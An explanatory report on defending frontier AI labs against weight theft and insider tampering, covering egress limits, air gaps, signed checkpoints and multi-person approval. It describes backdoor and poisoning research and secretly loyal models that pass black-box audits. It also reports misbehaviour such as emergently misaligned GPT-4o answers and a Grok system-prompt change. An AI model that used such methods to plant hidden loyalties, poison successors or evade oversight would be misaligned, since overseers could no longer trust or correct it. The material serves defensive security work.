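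The gap is so wide because the protection slows communication but barely affects calculation. Sending one instruction from the processor to an AI chip took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, and a single step in generating text can involve nearly 200 instructions. In a simulated version of that step, sending the instructions one at a time made the protected machine 2.4 times slower than the unprotected one. Bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4 percent.

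Other measurements vary similarly. NVIDIA's own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on newer chips found losses of 1 to 7.5 percent. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, still found losses of 13 to 27 percent, which they also attributed to the connection between processor and chip. All these figures come from companies with a stake in the technology, and Asad and Grunseid assumed it was secure. Even so, a well-run lab can probably serve a large model this way for a few percent of its computing budget.

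Training loses more performance, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent on eight chips. The same loss would add $20 million to $30 million to a $200 million training run. The real figure could be higher, since frontier training connects thousands of chips across many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not test connections between servers.

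Size has also been a constraint, because NVIDIA's current protection covers at most eight chips at once. Eight B200s have just under 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, slightly too little for Kimi K3, the large open model described earlier, which takes up 1.56 terabytes. NVIDIA says the protection on its next platform, Vera Rubin, covers a full rack of 72 chips. That platform is already in full production and shipping to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*.

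A lab can own chips that support confidential computing without turning it on, and outsiders can't tell how many closed frontier models run with it. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides confidential computing, reports having worked with Meta on running Llama models and with Workshop Labs on further training of Kimi K2 Thinking, so it has already been used with a trillion-parameter model. Labs may also use several kinds of hardware, as Anthropic does, training and running its models on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) points out that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data center that runs them. Anthropic has set out two designs for its own use, one for AI chips with built-in protection and another that extends an ordinary processor's protection to chips without it. A study of using confidential computing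 throughout model research was also on Anthropic's February 2026 list of candidates, but it wasn't one of the two candidates Anthropic chose.

### Egress limits

Weights are unusually large for secrets, and an egress limit takes advantage of this. If a thief sends a file over a network at a constant speed,

time = size / rate

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it at 10 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours, so someone who started on a Friday evening could finish on Saturday night. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes about 116 days.

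A cap on transfer speed delays theft but doesn't prevent it, so 116 days is long enough only if the lab notices the copying before then. xAI says it discovered Xuechen Li's copying after 17 days. A thief limited to 100 kilobytes per second could take 147 gigabytes in that time. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, long enough for a thief to take 5 terabytes at the same rate.

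The formula also assumes that the thief wants the whole file. RAND advises labs to assume 4 bits per weight, because models compressed that far still work decently. Many large models are made up of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore suggests treating the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. The table applies this to a one-terabyte model, with three of RAND's example caps in the lower rows.

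| Cap on outgoing data | Full file (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | A tenth of the file (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 14 hours | 3 hours |
| 100 KB per second | 116 days | 58 days | 12 days |
| 50 GB per month (isolated network, SL5) | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the file per year (all connections, SL4) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB per hour (research server, SL3) | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

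A thief can also copy over several connections at once. With ten connections, each capped at 100 kilobytes per second, the theft takes 12 days instead of 116. At SL4, RAND therefore calls for a limit on the combined rate of all connections, enforced in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more. A hardware limit is harder to remove because an administrator can change a software setting in seconds but has to enter a guarded room to replace a cable.

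Limits on network egress don't slow copying to physical media. A fast portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second can copy the full terabyte in about 17 minutes. A lab that limits egress therefore also needs to disable ports and ban people from bringing devices near the machines.

The biggest practical obstacle to capping outbound data is that every answer to a customer is data leaving the lab. If a million people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second and about 4 bytes per token, the lab is sending out about 200 megabytes of legitimate traffic per second, or a terabyte in under an hour and a half, so a cap low enough to hinder a thief would shut down the service.

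A lab could instead apply the cap to each server. A server that produces 10,000 tokens per second sends out only about 40 kilobytes per second, and at that rate copying out a terabyte would take more than nine months. This works against a thief who controls a few servers, but much less well against an administrator of the whole fleet, who could take a different piece of the model from each machine. At SL4, RAND would also pass all outgoing traffic through simple, specialized hardware that handles only requests to the model, so a thief would have to disguise weights as answers.

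Labs also have legitimate reasons to move whole models, such as sending a new version to another data center. Those transfers need an exemption from the cap, and an insider stealing weights would try to use that exemption.

Some of RAND's experts called output limits an incredibly useful tool that need not significantly restrict legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming that work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A very low cap is workable for a research server that returns charts and test scores, but not for a public chatbot.

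Anthropic has used egress limits, which restrict outbound data, since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than most of the 100-plus controls the company added, which also included approval by a second person for access to weights. The document contains no figure for the limits. According to Anthropic, security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use, and the company expects to lower the limits over time until copying the weights undetected becomes very difficult. Setting the limits had already helped in a simpler way, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why.

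Among insiders, ASL-3 covered only "basic" ones, whom Anthropic defined as people without access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request temporary access, counted as a sophisticated insider and was out of scope. The egress limits may well have hindered sophisticated insiders too, but Anthropic did not claim that its ASL-3 protections as a whole would stop them.

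### Isolated networks

RAND's third kind of restricted interface is an isolated, or air-gapped, network, which has no connection to the outside world. It is for researchers who need complete freedom, and it lets them run any code and read any weight. The lab disables external connections such as USB and Bluetooth and ensures that no electronic devices enter or leave the room. An authorized user can then take out only what they can memorize or carry on paper. Printed at 3,000 characters a page, a terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages.

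The protection therefore depends on how thorough the search at the door is, and RAND expects it to become harder to make sure that nobody is carrying a digital device. At SL5, RAND adds armed guards, frequent inspections and a rule that nobody works with the system alone. Several people must review anything that leaves, so the 50-gigabyte monthly allowance in the table is stricter than it looks.

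Isolation is expensive and slows work down. Researchers have to come to the room in person, and engineers can't connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault. Isolation also makes it hard to sell a product, because customers need access to the model. To serve customers, RAND proposed adapting the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that organizations use to guard their most important cryptographic keys. The new version would hold the weights and run and fine-tune the model, but would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

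Anthropic began exploring isolated networks in April 2026 as part of a plan to prototype its main workflows under extreme security. In May it postponed the deadline for the prototypes from the middle of that month to the end of September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

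By October Anthropic was more positive. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, listed the controls it would need, and begun putting some of them into production. It now plans to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". This is a real but limited change from May. Serving a finished model involves a few predictable kinds of traffic, so it is probably much easier to isolate than research. The prototypes also largely left out physical security, on which an air gap depends, although Anthropic added data-center security to its goals the same month. Anthropic did not publish how much productivity was lost, which is what other labs would most like to know.

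Anthropic's other chosen project concerned altered weights instead of stolen ones. The company built a prototype that checks whether its service's answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began to sign all model output that passes between its internal systems. This signing has so far caught one harmless glitch.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

A lab that did all this well would still leak algorithmic know-how, meaning the methods that make training cheaper or models better, such as a change to the architecture or a recipe for preparing data. A description of one method might be 10 kilobytes, which would pass through a cap of 100 kilobytes per second in a tenth of a second. An engineer can also memorize it. Ding's documents contained this kind of information, as did the conversations that the recorder at OpenAI could have picked up.

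More people also need the know-how than need the weights, as RAND points out. A lab can have its researchers work with the weights through an interface, but they can't improve a method they aren't allowed to understand. They also discuss methods in meetings, write them down and see them on each other's screens, so the know-how isn't in a single file that the lab can guard.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways for an attacker to obtain such insights and concluded that the main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The lower of their five levels mostly extend ordinary need-to-know rules. The upper two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Those measures would seriously hinder a research company, because researchers often make progress by hearing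 what other teams have tried. OpenAI's shared code repository was nearly the opposite of compartmentalized.

A thief can run stolen weights within the week, but using a stolen training method also requires data, chips and months of work. A rival lab or a government may be able to supply all three. It may even prefer the method, because stolen weights gradually fall behind newer models, and a good method can improve every model it trains afterwards.

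## Fine-tuning outside the approved process

An insider can do a lot of harm with a model without taking its weights out of the lab. Someone who can start a training job can make an altered copy and run it on the lab's own chips and software, which egress limits do not prevent. The insider might use the copy privately to get answers that the released model refuses to give, or secretly replace the original with it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists malicious modification among the main things a rogue employee or contractor could do to an internal model.

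Such a job is hard to notice at a company where many people fine-tune models. There seems to be no public record of an employee running one at a frontier lab, which may mean that it hasn't happened or that nobody has caught it. The evidence comes from experiments, mostly on small open models.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. If *W* is one of these matrices, LoRA replaces it with

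*W′ = W + BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. At rank 16, *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. *A* condenses the 8,192 numbers entering the layer into 16, and *B* spreads those 16 back out into 8,192 corrections to the layer's output.

*W* contains 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers. *A* and *B* together contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144, or 0.39 percent as many. The change can depend on only 16 features of the input, but that is often enough, probably because fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already has.

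The trained addition is called an adapter. For a model with 500 such matrices, it would take up about 260 megabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 67 gigabytes for the matrices. A user can load it next to the unchanged weights or merge it into them, which leaves the model the same size. The training job still has to run the whole model, so it needs chips that can hold the model. But it needs much less additional memory than full fine-tuning, and someone could easily mistake it for an ordinary experiment.

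An attacker may not need a training job. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) investigates whether a general-purpose language model, following plain-English instructions, can plant hidden behavior in another model by editing its weights directly. A lab that monitored only its training jobs would miss such an edit.

### What a little training can do

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with most of the harmful requests they tried. Such services can screen customers' training data, but an insider's fine-tuning job might bypass that screening. In 2025, Anthropic considered it likely that fine-tuning could easily bypass or remove a model's safeguards. It wrote that its safeguards might not pass its own tests if untrusted users could fine-tune the model without moderation.

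Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior in unrelated areas. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity, to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. A researcher could therefore produce a badly behaved model by accident, which is a reason to record fine-tuning jobs even if the lab trusts everyone who runs them.

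Backdoors are harder to find because the hidden behavior stays dormant until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. That number barely changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set.

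Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

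They found the same pattern in quite different settings:

| Behavior when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German after training on number lists | 0% | 72% |
| Takes on a 19th-century persona after training on archaic bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads other digits as a 7 (a small image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

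The cheating experiment is the closest to what labs do. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of bad behavior together with a prompt that openly asks for it, so that the model links the behavior to the request and behaves well otherwise. In this experiment, that prompt became a trigger for misaligned answers. After training on 970 examples, a fifth of which showed cheating, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7 percent of the time under the special prompt, compared with 4.3 percent before the training. Under an ordinary prompt, the trained model's rate was 4.5 percent, so a test with ordinary prompts would have found almost nothing.

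The explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (Michael). Training could link German to either, and it favors the task because the task is the stronger signal. The clean examples show the same task without any German, which leaves only the name to explain it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the trait that a student model shows is

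*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* are how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, and with *q* at 1, the formula gives a share of 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 percent when 100,000 clean ones are added. These figures are close to the measured 0 and 72 percent, but they are weak evidence for the idea because the researchers chose the constants to illustrate it. The formula also can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

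Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and purpose-built data, and didn't test full fine-tuning of larger models. If the effect also occurs in frontier models, a lab can't safely approve training datasets one at a time. A reviewer could train a test model on each of two datasets, find nothing wrong with either, and approve both, even though training on them together plants a backdoor.

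### Versions without safeguards

Labs also deliberately make model versions without safeguards. They train "helpful-only" models to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Evaluators need these models because they can't measure a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon if it refuses to answer. Red-teamers use them too.

An insider with access to a helpful-only version does not need to fine-tune anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* therefore recommends that labs tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use versions with reduced safeguards. It also recommends separate counts of those who can query internal models, those who can fine-tune them, and those who can access the weights, including the weights of retired but still capable models. Separate counts are useful because a lab that reported only who could copy weights might leave out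 a much larger group who could fine-tune. Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access based on need, possibly with security clearances for the highest.

A lab could also keep fewer of these versions. One suggestion, from an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, was to fine-tune a model for each evaluation that needs one and delete the weights afterwards. This would leave fewer dangerous files to steal or misuse. But the lab would then run safeguard-removing jobs regularly, so an unauthorized one would stand out less. The lab would also have to make sure that every copy was deleted.

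### Secret loyalties

The most worrying change an insider could make is probably one that serves a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model. The paper mentions a deployed frontier model that looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model is presumably xAI's Grok 4, which users saw searching for Elon Musk's posts in July 2025. Any loyalty this showed was not secret, because users could see the searches.

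In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Dave Banerjee sorts secret loyalties by how many situations bring them out and by how far the attacker has fixed the model's actions in advance. They range from a simple backdoor with one trigger and one response to a model that works out for itself, in any situation, how to help the person it serves. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that models did not yet have the awareness and planning ability needed for the latter, but might acquire them soon. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data* describes how, once AI systems do most AI research, a secretly loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty.

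Banerjee and Aarne focus especially on executives, because a chief executive can often override security controls, has plausible business reasons for unusual access, and may influence the people who would review that access. Junior engineers pose a different risk because they work directly on training data and weights and attract less attention.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a simple version to see whether anyone could detect it. They trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The altered models encouraged users toward extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views favoring that politician. All three did so in about 70 percent of new test conversations with such users, in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user lacked those views,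 and in at most 1 percent where the views favored somebody else.

Auditors who could only query the models found nothing unless they knew the politician's name. Even when they knew what kind of user to imitate, each of five standard techniques failed in all 30 attempts on every model. When they knew the name, asking the model directly about its loyalty worked in 10 to 17 percent of attempts, depending on the model, and no other technique exceeded 13 percent. This may be partly because the loyalty was fragile. An automated auditor that knew both the name and the conditions brought out the behavior in only 40 to 50 percent of conversations, and an unaltered small model produced similar answers more often than that.

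Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate a random sample of 100 for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven received the worst rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three received the worst rating, and one of those was poisoned. These numbers are tiny, but the ratings would have given an investigator somewhere to start.

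Banerjee thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than bad goals that models develop on their own. The list of people an attacker might want a model to serve is fairly short, and models from different companies can check each other because they are unlikely to share a loyalty. The experiment suggests that an auditor has more possibilities to test than that list, because the auditor has to guess the conditions as well as the person. With 50 people, 50 sets of conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an audit would take 50,000 conversations. A large lab could run that audit on its main model, but could hardly run it on every version its researchers make.

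### Controlling variants instead of testing them

Testing each version would also not work because two altered copies can behave identically on every question in a test and differently on the next question. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

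Inspecting the weights has limits as well. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model, along with a description of the intended change. It flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with backdoors and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, but it flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. It caught 41 of the 48 adapters when it instead read a comparison of the original and altered models' outputs. Nobody in the study tried to evade the method, as an insider might.

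A lab can avoid much of this testing if it controls which variants exist. It would test a limited number thoroughly, let staff make new ones only through the approved process, and set up its machines to run only models that the process has released. The lab would then have tested every model in use, and it wouldn't need to know how other possible variants behave.

Of these measures, the limit on what the machines will run provides most of the protection. An unapproved copy that can't run does little harm inside the lab, whether someone made it by training or by editing the file directly. Limits on training add a second barrier and also make it harder to produce a small adapter for use elsewhere.

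This rule is harder to apply in research, because researchers constantly have to run untested variants, if only to test them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that internal models change through many short-lived versions, and that small changes can add up to a much riskier system. A workable rule would probably let a checkpoint from any recorded job run in a closed research environment, but allow only tested checkpoints to serve customers or work on the company's code. This would protect everyone who relies on the main model. It would do less to stop an insider who only wants dangerous answers for themselves, since they could get those in the research environment.

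According to the same guidance, arguments that controls deny someone the opportunity to do harm are strongest when people regularly try to break those controls. A lab could ask a few of its engineers to try to get a harmless but unapproved model running in production, and see whether anyone stops them.

### Poisoned jobs, stolen copies and permitted misuse

The argument is weakest against someone who tampers within the approved process. An insider who slips poisoned examples into an approved training job gets an approved model with a valid record and fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for such attacks, ahead of direct changes to the weights. They think insiders are especially well placed to poison fine-tuning data, because labs may check it less carefully than text from the internet and insiders can study the filters.

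Filters would have to be extraordinarily good to solve this. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9 percent of poisoned text. To get 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each through the filter, an attacker would have to submit about 287 million poisoned tokens, which is only 0.00029 percent of the total. Some poisoned text has no visible sign for a filter to detect, as with the number lists that contained no German. Banerjee and Aarne also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, which got past a reviewing model that had exact details of how the attack worked. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone with access to the training pipeline could also compromise the model meant to monitor the result.

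Access control can't replace testing for this kind of tampering, but it reduces the number of models the lab has to test and the number of people who could have tampered with them, which makes a thorough audit more practical.

A lab can control which variants of a model exist only while the weights stay inside the lab. Someone who steals a copy can fine-tune it on rented chips and run the result, so passing a refusal test shows little about how dangerous a theft would be. The lab should instead measure what a helpful-only version can do, though even that may underestimate the danger, since a thief with expert data could add abilities.

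The argument also doesn't cover people who misuse legitimate access. A red-teamer with permission to use a helpful-only model might ask it for help with a real attack. The model is on the approved list and the account is valid, so every check on the weights passes. Anthropic's contractors were in a similar position when their feedback platforms ran without biological filters. Keeping the group small, leaving outside filters on for anyone who doesn't need them off, and recording conversations would all help, but these measures are unrelated to which variants exist.

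The argument holds up well for the remaining case, an employee who makes or installs an altered model without permission. A lab that checks what it runs can stop this person by noticing that the file isn't one it approved, without having to recognize a backdoor.

### Recording and reviewing training

To approve a model sensibly, a lab has to know where it came from. Banerjee and Aarne describe an ideal record that would include, for every step of training, the weights before and after, the data, the settings, the random seeds and the intermediate calculations. They acknowledge that storage would be a serious bottleneck. A trillion weights at two bytes each take 2 terabytes, so saving them at each of 100,000 steps would require 200 petabytes for the weights alone.

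A less demanding method is to record the inputs (the starting checkpoint, code, data and settings) and rerun the job if someone becomes suspicious. Large training runs don't repeat exactly, so an investigator can't easily tell tampering from ordinary variation. Banerjee and Aarne want more research into repeatable training. Fine-tuning is a better place to start than full training runs, because the jobs are short and a lab could run some of them twice. If a job trains only an adapter, the lab could even save a checkpoint at every step.

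The record is reliable only if the code and data behind it are. In May 2025, Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, assigned critical parts of that code to particular teams, and had engineers sign their changes cryptographically. It also verified signatures when turning code into running software. To save time, it used Claude to help review routine changes, so those reviews depended partly on a model.

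Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing data where nobody can overwrite it unnoticed, logging every change and filter, and requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. Labs should also record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, since a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. They can check that nobody has weakened a filter by planting known bad examples and seeing whether the filter catches them. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that labs should also review the final mixture as a whole and treat any later addition, even of clean data, as a new dataset.

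Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of these measures slow people down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. A researcher who runs twenty small experiments a day won't write a justification for each. Logging everything automatically would take almost none of the researcher's time, and the lab could reserve human review for models about to leave the research environment.

### Signed checkpoints and approved fingerprints

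A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. When an approved job finishes, the training system can compute the checkpoint's fingerprint and sign it with a secret key. Any machine that later loads the checkpoint can verify the signature and look for the fingerprint on a list of models approved for the intended use.

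Banerjee and Aarne favor this defense against a model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. They also want independent verification that a newly deployed model matches an authorized checkpoint, and regular checks after that, ideally through hardware. A check only at loading time would miss later changes to the weights in a machine's memory. Anthropic's prototype addresses a similar problem by checking whether answers come from a particular set of weights.

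Fingerprinting takes little computing. A terabyte takes about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, and machines that each hold part of the model can do it in parallel. Keeping track of the fingerprints is more of a nuisance. Compressing a model from 16 bits per weight to 4 changes its fingerprint, so each compressed or rearranged copy needs its own entry, and the lab has to trust the software that makes these copies.

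A signature proves only that whoever controls the key approved that exact file. An engineer who trains a model and can also sign it or edit the list can get around the check. The key should be kept in a separate system that signs only the results of recorded jobs, and changes to the list should need someone else's approval.

Adapters are easy to overlook because a machine can load one separately, leaving the main weights and their fingerprint unchanged. *BadEngram* (2026) examines a related weakness in models with a separate memory component. An attacker who replaced only that component could suppress the model's refusals whenever a trigger appeared. The approved list therefore has to name each permitted combination of main weights, adapters and other components. Customers' adapters need a different rule, because a company that sells fine-tuning can't test thousands of them by hand. It could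 tie each one to the account that ordered it and keep its usual filters around the model.

The system prompt, the written instructions a developer gives a model, also belongs on the list. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorization, bypassing the company's review process for such changes. The change didn't require altering the weights, so checking their fingerprint would not have detected it. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor, activating hidden behavior in weights the lab had already approved.

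## Approval by more than one person

Signed checkpoints and lists of approved models protect a lab only if no single person can sign a bad file or edit the list. Multi-party authorization requires at least two parties to approve a sensitive action, and two-party control requires exactly two. An insider then has to recruit, deceive or impersonate a colleague. How much harder that is than acting alone depends mostly on how carefully the colleague reviews the request.

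### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It compared the idea to vaults that open only with two people's keys, and to the reviews by several people that are already common in manufacturing and finance. By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the rule for its own model weights. An employee who wants access goes through four steps:

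1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device containing a secret that never leaves it. A stolen password is useless without the device, and a fake login page can't capture the secret.
2. The employee writes a justification. The approver can compare it with what the employee is supposed to be working on, and a false one is useful evidence later.
3. A second party approves the request when the employee makes it. Approval given in advance would amount to a permanent permission.
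4. The access expires automatically after a limited time.

Making approved access expire limits what someone can do with a stolen account. An engineer who needs the weights for four hours a week has live access for only 2.4 percent of the week, so someone who steals the account at a random moment will usually have to ask for approval. In February 2026 Anthropic required people using privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Expiry also makes an egress limit more effective. At 10 megabytes per second, copying a terabyte takes 28 hours, which would require 28 separate approvals if each lasted an hour, but only if the system also stops any jobs the person started when their access expires.

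Anthropic says that requiring a second party's approval makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. This benefit mainly concerns stolen accounts, and the scope of Anthropic's policy did not include dishonest employees who could request access to the weights. Anthropic's description also does not specify who the second party should be. A teammate can best judge whether the work needs the weights but is also the most likely to be a friend of the requester. A security officer is more independent but may not understand the work. For the riskiest actions, a lab could require approval from both.

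### Which actions need approval

A lab that required approval for everything would do very little research. It makes more sense to match the rule to how often people take an action and how much damage it could do:

| Action | How often | A plausible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights directly | Occasionally, if restricted interfaces cover most work | One colleague approves a few hours of access |
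| Exporting a full copy | Rarely | Several people approve, including a senior executive |
| Starting a training job | Constantly | Automatic recording, with approval only for jobs that remove safeguards or produce a model for wider use |
| Replacing a served model | Regularly | A second person confirms that the fingerprint matches a tested checkpoint |
| Changing the access rules | Occasionally | Two people from different teams approve, after a delay |

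The rule for exports comes from RAND, which also wants at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code. That would include the software that enforces the access rules. Updating sensitive code is probably the most important action in the table, because someone who can change the rules alone can remove the approval requirement everywhere else. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass approval for code updates by using a "force submit" feature, opening files directly or exploiting a flaw in the system.

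At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and making a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have time to see and block it. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

### Choosing *k* people out of *n*

Two-party control is a special case of *k*-of-*n* approval, in which any *k* of *n* designated people must agree. Making *n* larger than *k* lets work continue when someone is asleep or on holiday. Suppose a lab has five approvers and can reach each of them 90 percent of the time. A rule that requires all five could be met only 59 percent of the time, but a rule that requires any three could be met 99 percent of the time.

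The simplest way to enforce this is to have software count the approvals, but then whoever controls the software can fake the count. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published an alternative in 1979 that splits a secret key among several people. For a two-of-*n* rule, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, while one point alone reveals nothing because it is consistent with every possible key. A rule requiring three people uses a parabola instead of a line, and one requiring *k* people uses a curve of degree *k* − 1.

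A lab could split the key to an encrypted backup of its weights this way. The method is less suitable for daily work, because anyone who sees the reassembled key can use it alone from then on. Tamper-resistant hardware can avoid this by reassembling the key internally.

### What a second approver is worth

Suppose 50 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of being compromised, whether by a bribe, a threat, a grievance or a hacker. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rule works. The chance that at least one of the 50 is compromised during the year is

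1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If a theft needs two compromised people, the chance that exactly one is compromised no longer counts:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹) ≈ 0.12%

That is about a fortyfold improvement. But a thief doesn't need to find another thief if an honest colleague will approve the request without checking it. If colleagues approve one bad request in five, the yearly risk is

0.12% + (0.2 × 4.76%) ≈ 1.1%

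where 4.76 percent is the chance that exactly one person is compromised. Carelessness now accounts for almost nine-tenths of the risk. The calculation also assumes that the thief asks only once. If a thief could quietly try ten colleagues, the chance that at least one would agree is 89 percent, and the yearly risk would climb back to 4.4 percent. A refusal should therefore alert the security team, and it helps if the system picks the approver instead of the requester.

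All of this treats people as independent, meaning that the compromise of one makes the compromise of another no more likely. In reality colleagues share managers, friends, grievances and software. Suppose there is also a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a single event, such as a flaw in the approval system, that defeats all the approvers at once:

| People needed, including the requester | Independent, never careless | Approve one bad request in five | Same, plus a shared failure |
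|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Two | 0.12% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Three | 0.002% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

In the ideal case, requiring a third person cuts the risk about sixtyfold. If approvers are careless and can all fail for the same reason, a third person cuts the risk by only a little more than half, and adding more approvers can't bring it below 0.5 percent.

### Nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys

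The best-known two-person rule governs nuclear weapons. In an American Minuteman missile control center, two officers have to turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach. Normally a second crew in another control center must also send a launch command. Minuteman missiles have been on duty since 1962, and no unauthorized launch is publicly known. It is hard to tell how much the two-person rule contributed to this record, because secret codes, armed guards and regular crew screening also protect the missiles.

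Other checks in the same forces have failed badly. In August 2007 Air Force crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The procedures required several people to verify what the missiles were carrying, but one after another they skipped the check. Launch officers' jobs included watching each other, but in 2014 the Air Force implicated about 90 of them at a base in Montana in cheating on proficiency tests, either by taking part or by knowing about it and keeping quiet.

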